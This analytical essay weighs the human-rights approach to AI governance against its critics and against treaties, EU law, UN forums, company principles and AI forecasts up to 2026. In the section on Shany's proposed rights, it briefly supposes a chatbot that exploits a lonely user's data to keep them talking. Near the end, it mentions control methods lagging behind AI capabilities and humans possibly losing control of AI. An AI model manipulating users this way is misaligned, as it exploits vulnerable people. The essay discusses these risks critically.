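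The test makes the choice much clearer, but it does not determine how much a missed cancer or a loss of privacy should count. Canca is right that this takes moral reasoning, but her alternatives have the same difficulty, because a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree and neither theory has the authority to settle the matter. A court can settle it, at least in its own country. Courts elsewhere may weigh the two harms differently, which supports Canca's further point that the answers are less universal than the rights.

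Prabhakaran and colleagues use the removal of harmful posts from a platform to show both the value and the limits of thinking in terms of rights. They identify five groups whose rights are at stake: the people who write the posts, those they address, the wider audience, anyone the posts describe, and the moderators who have to read them. Removing a post may protect the reputation of the person it describes while restricting the writer's freedom of expression. Identifying the groups makes it harder to overlook someone, such as the moderators, who have a right to decent working conditions, but it does not rank the groups' claims.

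This objection does apply to Donahoe and Metzger. They call human rights a "fairly comprehensive" framework for governing AI but do not explain how to settle conflicts between rights, although human-rights law could have supplied much of the answer. They come closest to its proportionality test in an endnote, which cites a set of surveillance principles called *Necessary and Proportionate*.

### Western, individualistic, narrow or abstract

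In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha took up four other complaints. Her abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, lists the concerns that human rights may be too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract. She rejected all four and urged supporters to go beyond calling for a human-rights approach and build one.

Smuha answers the charge that human rights are Western by pointing to the many countries that agreed to the Universal Declaration, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020). This answer is incomplete because much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that a larger group of countries, including newly independent ones, helped shape the two 1966 covenants, and that anti-colonial movements used human rights against foreign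 rule. They concede that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for strategic ends, but think this does not cancel the wide support for those rights.

Human rights compare well with ethics codes, which is the useful comparison for Donahoe and Metzger. Su cites a survey of AI guidelines in which African and Latin American countries were not represented. People in those regions at least have a place in the UN's human-rights bodies.

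Gray questions the search for consensus in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. She cites Donahoe and Metzger for the claim that human rights have broader support than ethics codes, though she names Smuha in her criticism. She thinks human rights are most useful when people use them to challenge authority, including a state's authority to collect biometric data. She fears that lawyers and other experts will speak for everyone else, including people who do not think of their grievances in terms of rights. Her account fits the history of anti-colonial movements well. But a campaigner who invokes a right against a government has a stronger case if the government has already accepted that right, so Donahoe and Metzger's consensus is valuable for Gray's purposes too.

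The complaint about individualism is directed at the focus on the person, which Donahoe and Metzger consider an advantage. Smuha replies that protecting individuals also benefits society, since healthy and educated people are better able to care about the common good. This reply works less well for harms that are small for each person but large in total. A platform that makes millions of users slightly more hostile to one another may not violate any single user's rights in a way a court could recognise. Gray therefore wants impact assessments to cover collective and cumulative harms.

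One worry is that human rights are too narrow because they bind only states. Smuha answers that states increasingly enforce them between individuals and companies. Another worry is that human rights leave out important values. Prabhakaran and colleagues agree that the language of rights may not capture some collective goods and questions of fair distribution, and that things other than human life matter too. They say that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient.

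This is a reasonable defence of human rights, but it weakens part of the article's argument. Donahoe and Metzger say that a human-rights approach has the greatest potential to address "the full range of societal concerns" about AI, and that no new normative principles are needed. If fair distribution or animal welfare requires other principles, human rights are a minimum standard rather than the whole moral foundation.

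Smuha treats abstractness as a strength, because a general principle can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, and courts can turn it into more exact rules. Su makes the point with fairness, for which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan counted at least 21 definitions. Courts and campaigners have argued about equality and discrimination for decades, which narrows the plausible meanings, though not always to one, as the risk score in sentencing showed. A company that writes "fairness" into its principles starts without that history.

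### Weak enforcement

Su writes that international enforcement of human rights hardly exists beyond the power to stigmatise, though regional systems such as Europe's may do better. One of her examples is SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial-recognition products helped the government watch the Uighur minority in Xinjiang. Even if someone proved that the company had systematically violated human rights, the victims would have no clear legal remedy and could only try to turn public opinion against the company.

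National courts have achieved more. According to Su, an algorithm in Arkansas cut home care so sharply that severely disabled people spent hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet, until a court stopped the state from using it. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, a British court ruled that police use of facial recognition had violated human rights and data-protection law, but did not halt all use of the technology.

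*Bridges* shows that human-rights law can constrain a government's use of AI, at least where independent judges can enforce it. The legal claim rested on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty that British courts apply. A Uighur in Xinjiang has the same right to privacy under the Universal Declaration, but no comparable court to enforce it.

Donahoe and Metzger had already conceded that no state fully complies with human rights and that accountability still needed work. The objection is stronger against their comparison of human rights with ethics codes, because a government that controls its own courts can ignore human rights just as an outsider can ignore a code. Su nevertheless considers a national legal system informed by human rights better than corporate ethics. The British case supports her view, because a court can rule against the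 police only if it has a law to apply.

### Economic power and box-ticking

Su also discusses the criticism, associated with the historian Samuel Moyn, that human rights do little about the gap between rich and poor. In *Bridges*, the right to private life protected people from the police but did not affect the wider surveillance economy that makes facial recognition so common. Similarly, someone may win back a welfare payment that a computer wrongly stopped without changing the policies that led the government to automate welfare. Su cites research suggesting that even lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to help the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

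Her counterexample is a 2021 decision against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. Canadian privacy regulators ruled that the company had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance, and rejected its argument that Canadian law did not apply. The decision went beyond individual grievances because it concerned a whole population. But the regulators applied Canadian laws on personal information, so the case is better evidence for strong privacy legislation than for international human-rights law.

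Donahoe and Metzger do not promise to change who owns AI or who profits from it. The criticism applies to their claim to cover the full range of concerns, but not to their narrower claim about government accountability.

Su's criticism of impact assessments applies more directly to the article, because they are among its main practical proposals. Su warns that a company may come to treat being assessed as an achievement in itself, and may use the paperwork to defend itself against the people it has harmed.

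Her main example is Facebook in Myanmar. UN investigators had concluded that the company played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. Facebook then commissioned an outside firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights there. According to Su, the firm concluded in 2018 that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human-rights harm in Myanmar. Under the UN Guiding Principles, that finding would relieve Facebook of any responsibility to help provide a remedy.

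Mark Latonero had recommended impact assessments for AI in 2018, and he and Aaina Agarwal later studied the assessment of Facebook. Su reports that they found it had not adequately examined the most serious effects of Facebook's presence and product. They still thought such assessments worthwhile if the assessments covered technical and social factors together. Gray draws on the same study to argue that an assessment gives only "a veneer of accountability" unless it is part of a wider process of due diligence.

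Su's other example is weaker. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour at the Bisha mine in Eritrea "remote". Five years later the Canadian Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the mine's Canadian owner in Canada. Their allegations do not contradict the finding about child labour, and the court had not decided whether the abuse took place. The case does show that a human-rights policy and a reassuring audit do not necessarily protect a company from a lawsuit.

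Donahoe and Metzger do not mention the Myanmar assessment, which appeared before their article. They recommend Microsoft's assessments as a model without asking how independent an assessor can be when the company pays for the work. Su adds that arguments about how to assess a system can distract from the question of whether anyone should build it. The proportionality test can cover that question, but it helps most before a company releases a product, and Facebook was already operating in Myanmar when it commissioned the assessment.

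## What governments, the UN and companies adopted, up to December 2026

Governments began writing human rights into AI texts within weeks of the article's publication. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles that include respect for human rights. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that gives human rights a central place. Both texts are voluntary, and both mix ethics with human rights, so the article's contrast between those two approaches was already weakening. Donahoe and Metzger had argued for something similar, but so had many others, so the resemblance does not show that they influenced either text.

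### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, joined the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, but China did not.

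A state that joins the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. It must provide for transparency, oversight, equality, privacy and accountability for harm. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions, and must have a way to complain to an authority. Governments must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones, as Donahoe and Metzger recommended.

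The treaty's wording is very general. Article 9, for example, requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability", but lets the state choose the measures. The drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights. People involved in the talks told the law professor Yuval Shany that the drafters dropped the idea because agreement on a list was politically out of reach (*The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, 2025).

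The treaty covers public authorities and any company acting for them. For all other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations, mainly through its own AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025. If a Ukrainian firm sells hiring software to a private employer, Ukraine therefore decides which measures apply to the sale, and the treaty's detailed obligations do not apply.

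States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. The security exception could cover an intelligence agency's use of facial recognition to watch citizens, and state surveillance was one of the main concerns in the article.

By 15 June 2026 the treaty, the only binding one on AI, had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At the end of June, two years after the treaty's adoption, the Dutch government's treaty database listed no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence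 and Human Rights*). The treaty was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

### The EU's impact assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making one of the article's practical proposals compulsory. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must set out:

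- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

They then send the results to a national supervisory authority.

The duty falls on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A European court that bought the sentencing program described earlier would probably have to make such an assessment, but a private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants would not, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The organisation does the assessment itself and does not need the authority's approval to go ahead, so Su's warning about box-ticking applies here too. Developers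 have a separate duty, close to human rights by design, to look for risks to fundamental rights while they build a high-risk system.

None of this applied yet in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay is 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the Act. The impact assessment rule covers listed uses, so its start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Because the EU relies on the AI Act to apply the Council of Europe's treaty to companies, the delay also postpones much of the treaty's effect on them in Europe.

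The Omnibus loosened the rules but also added two prohibitions, on AI "nudification" apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. The EU could quickly agree to ban specific, widely hated uses, but found it harder to make thousands of organisations examine ordinary systems that might harm someone.

### Agreement and its limits at the UN

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries including China co-sponsored it, and the Assembly approved it without a vote. In 2012 the Human Rights Council had affirmed that the rights people have offline must also be protected online, and the resolution extends this principle to the whole life cycle of AI systems. It also calls on states and others to stop using systems that cannot comply with human-rights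 law. The resolution is a recommendation and does not cover military AI, but it is the best evidence for Donahoe and Metzger's expectation that states would reaffirm their old commitments when a new technology arrived.

In July 2024 the US State Department published a guide to managing AI's risks to human rights. The guide connected the US standards agency's technical risk framework with international human-rights law, much as Donahoe and Metzger had asked policymakers and technologists to do. Donahoe had by then left the Stanford incubator for the department, where she served under President Biden as special envoy and coordinator for digital freedom, but her post there does not establish that the article shaped the guide.

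Her office also worked with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the United States chaired in 2023. In June 2025 the coalition published a non-binding Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, warning that governments and others already use AI systematically to suppress dissent. Twenty-four countries endorsed it, according to ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* (2025). They asked governments and companies to respect human rights throughout the life of AI systems, with particular attention to transparency, accountability and marginalised groups.

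The UN's newest forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The Dialogue cannot make rules, and its mandate excludes military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The mandate provides for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

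The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of growing agreement. One was that human rights, especially the protection of children, must be considered at every stage of AI's life cycle, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. None of the four areas contains a ban, although campaign groups had cited resolution 78/265 and asked the co-chairs to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and the lethal use of force by AI, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

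The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building up countries' technical capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Building capacity is a reasonable priority for a government with few data centres and engineers, and it does not conflict with human rights. But it is hard to predict where states will spend their effort from their shared commitment to human rights.

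### The United States and China since 2025

Donahoe and Metzger feared that authoritarian governments would use AI as an occasion to abandon human-rights norms, and they looked to democracies to resist. They did not foresee that the United States would itself withdraw from human-rights institutions. In February 2025 President Trump ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council. That November the United States did not attend the Council's regular review of the US human-rights record. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would also leave the Freedom Online Coalition.

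American officials took the same position on AI. When the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States was the only country to object, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

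China moved closer to the UN, supporting a global framework and arguing that every country should have a say. In Geneva its ambassador chose to speak on "bridging AI divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

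This emphasis on access and development fits China's long-standing view of which rights come first. It also appeals to poorer countries for reasons unrelated to authoritarianism. The new organisation could become the alternative framework Donahoe and Metzger warned about, with weaker commitments to privacy and free expression. Chinese officials have so far described it as a platform for innovation, so this remains a risk. Donahoe and Metzger's hope that united democracies would draw reluctant states along has clearly weakened.

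### What companies write, and what they do

Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of forbidden uses. The new principles still mention human rights, but as a general aim rather than a limit. They call for oversight and due diligence to help align the company's work with human rights.

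Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the Universal Declaration more directly. Its 2023 constitution listed principles for training Claude, several of which paraphrased the Declaration. One favoured the answer most supportive of freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The model criticised and revised its own answers in light of a principle, then judged which of two answers followed a principle better, and Anthropic used those judgements to train it further. Anthropic said it chose the Declaration partly because people from many legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it, reasoning that applies Donahoe and Metzger's argument from legitimacy to a model's behaviour.

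In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that explains at length the character and judgement it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh values such as privacy, equal treatment and political freedom, and forbids it to help anyone seize illegitimate power. The constitution no longer includes a list of principles taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This may well produce better behaviour, since a sentence about brotherhood gives little guidance on a hard case. But both companies rewrote their commitments without asking anyone's permission, as one would expect from the article's objection to ethics codes.

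A dispute in February 2026 complicates that objection. The US Department of War threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it removed two safeguards from its terms, including a ban on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused, according to Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's human-rights centre. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues.

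The UN Guiding Principles rely on states to protect people from companies. In this case, a company's voluntary rule protected citizens' privacy from their government. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when national demands conflict with them, but the Principles offer no protection to a company that does so. An ethics code can therefore sometimes protect people where human-rights law fails to, but only for as long as the company is willing to accept the consequences of following it.

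Shany found that some major AI companies have only very general human-rights policies, which don't specify the rights that apply to each product. These companies also tend not to provide independent complaints procedures. There are signs of more practical work. In July 2026 the UN human-rights office and Business for Social Responsibility, the firm that had assessed Facebook in Myanmar, began a project on building human-rights due diligence into the design of AI products, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). In October Microsoft and the Council of Europe (2026) signed an agreement to cooperate on human rights and AI. The article had called for human rights by design seven years before the design project began, which suggests that the idea has moved slowly into engineering.

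### Shany's case for new rights

Donahoe and Metzger wrote that AI needs no new normative principles. Shany disagrees. He thinks existing rights protect many of the interests that AI threatens, but not all, and often too vaguely to be of use. He proposes an international AI bill of human rights containing seven rights:

1. access to AI systems
2. protection from AI's harms to privacy
3. freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness
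4. transparency and explanation
5. freedom from manipulation by algorithms
6. a human decision and human contact
7. accountability for harm.

Much of the list builds on existing rights. Accountability extends the right to a remedy, and Shany presents the right of access as partly an application of the right to benefit from scientific progress. For these rights, he mainly wants more detail, such as how developers should test for bias. Donahoe and Metzger could accept that without giving up their claim.

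Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. The program is accurate, treats groups fairly, uses only data it may lawfully use, and gives its reasons. It is hard to name an existing human right that the bank has violated. Under the right to a human decision that Shany proposes, the applicant could still insist that a person make the decision or properly review it. Shany thinks it may be degrading to be subject to a machine's authority in important matters. The right would not cover trivial decisions, such as what appears in a social media feed, and governments could limit it under the proportionality test. In criminal cases, a machine could not make the decision alone, even with the defendant's consent.

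The article's claim can be defended by saying that this right only spells out human dignity, which the Universal Declaration already protects. But almost any new right could count as an application of dignity, so this defence leaves the claim with almost no content. Shany's example of manipulation raises the same problem. Freedom of thought forbids complete control of a person's mind, but it offers much less protection against a chatbot that uses what it knows about a lonely user to keep them talking. Deciding where persuasion becomes a violation requires a new moral judgement, even if it starts from an old right.

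Some of the specialists whom Shany consulted preferred to let courts and scholars develop existing rights case by case. He attributes the disagreement partly to differing views on whether judges should make new law and whether states could agree on new standards in the present political climate. He also notes wider fears among people who work on human rights that adding many new rights would devalue the old ones, and that asking for them would imply that people had no protection in the meantime. Shany answers that few cases reach the courts, and that elected bodies have a better claim than judges to write new norms.

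Shany and the article are closer on tactics than they appear. Donahoe and Metzger expected any newly negotiated framework to be weaker than the existing one. The people Shany consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and would be heavily diluted if it came. He therefore recommends starting with a non-binding declaration, and points out that the Universal Declaration began that way and led to binding treaties 18 years later.

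### Risse's "trilemma"

In 2019, Mathias Risse asked whether intelligent machines might unsettle the foundations of human rights. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, written for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, he argues that regulation serves human rights only when it is backed by the practical ability to enforce rules, control over the leading technology, and a real commitment to rights. In his view, China has the first two but lacks the commitment. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly, and he also finds its commitment to rights seriously deficient. The EU has the commitment but builds few of the leading systems.

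The requirement that a regulator control the technology seems too strong. If a French agency uses software that cuts off a Paris resident's benefits, the harm comes from how the agency uses it, and a French court can order the agency to stop, wherever the software was made. Risse's argument is stronger when the danger comes from how a company trains its most powerful models, because a government elsewhere can influence that only by threatening to close its market.

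Risse also writes that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human-rights framework. This overstates the position, because the two powers have each left one covenant unratified and the EU as an organisation is a party to neither. He concludes that the tools exist but the will to use them is missing. This supports Donahoe and Metzger on principles but makes their argument much less reassuring. They presented the framework's standing among governments as a practical advantage over ethics codes, but that advantage depends on governments wanting to use the framework.

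### If advanced AI comes soon

The article set general AI aside as something that "may never exist". Many forecasters now expect it but disagree widely about when it will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

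The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, answered 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before much of the evidence behind the November forecast appeared, and the milestones are not identical, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

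If the later dates are right, courts have time to interpret old rights and states have time to ratify treaties, but the nearer dates leave almost none. The EU's impact assessments would begin in December 2027. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, the EU's 16-month delay to its rules allows a fivefold to sixteenfold increase.

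The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that the right to life obliges states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats before anyone has died. The United States is bound by the covenant, so if its government took the forecasts seriously, it would have a legal reason as well as a political one to restrain a dangerous project. The covenant also limits what governments may do to people in an emergency, which would matter if a few officials or executives controlled systems far more capable than everyone else's.

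The law is much weaker on the rest of the problem. It has no rules on how engineers should keep such a system under control, or on what chance of catastrophe a state may accept in return for better medicine. Its procedures mostly begin only when an identifiable victim complains about an identifiable violation, and no court could provide a remedy if people lost control of AI. The law also offers limited protection in the milder outcome, where AI stays under human control but does most office work. The covenant on work and living standards requires only gradual progress, and it does not bind the United States, where companies build most of the leading systems.
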